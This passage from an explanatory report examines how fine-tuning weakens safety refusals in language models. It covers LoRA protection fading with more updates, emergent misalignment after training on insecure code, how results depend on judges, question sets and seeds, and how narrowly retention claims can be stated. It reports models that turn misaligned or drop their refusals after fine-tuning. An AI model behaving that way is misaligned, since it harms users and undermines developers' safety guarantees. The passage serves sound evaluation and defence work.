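LoRA's apparent protection of refusals in Qwen also weakened with longer training. With batches of 32, five passes over 100 examples take about 20 updates, while five passes over 5,000 examples take about 785. A developer who plans 785 updates can't rely on a test run after 20 updates, and should run at least one trial well beyond 785 to see whether the protection is about to fail.

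### Verdicts that depend on the evaluation

Some of the apparent differences between methods come from how researchers run the tests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can also depend on which safety benchmark is used or which judge scores the answers.

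In the first study of emergent misalignment, by Betley and colleagues in 2025, the measured misalignment rate depended heavily on the choice of questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Kaczér and colleagues used the same eight questions, each in three formats. Their results can still help rank defences, but the absolute rates may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

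A favourable result may also not hold on harder prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein found that an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B looked safe on ordinary prompts but behaved much like the fully trained model when prompts pushed it towards misbehaviour. An early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, however, did no worse on such prompts than the control trained on secure code.

Using language models as judges adds uncertainty. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, two models scored the same 100 completions and agreed only moderately (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of their answers with a stronger judge, which changed the absolute scores but not the ranking of the methods. It is therefore safer to claim that one method protects better than another than to give an absolute figure, such as only 1% of answers being harmful.

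### How far a retention claim can reach

A retention claim should cover only the prompts, judge and training budget used to test it. Suppose the model with protected refusals passes its test after 785 updates. The developer could claim that the loss stayed within the margin after 785 updates with this data, learning rate and adapter, as measured on a stated set of harmful and harmless requests under a stated scoring rule. None of these experiments could support the broader claim that fine-tuning preserves safety.

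Like the bound for zero failures, the claim covers only prompts like those in the test. Other kinds of harm, other languages and deliberate attempts to break the model need separate tests and results.

The developer should choose the judge and set its threshold before the test, and have people check a sample of its decisions. If the loss falls outside the margin when scored by a second reasonable judge, the claim holds only under the first judge's scoring rule, and the developer should report both results.

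If the developer deploys the tested weights and never changes them, the retention claim needs to cover only that model. If customers can fine-tune the model further, the developer has to test it after training on representative customer data with the largest number of updates and the highest learning rate that the service allows. The developer also has to repeat the training with different random seeds, because in three of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, misalignment was significant with one seed but not with the other.
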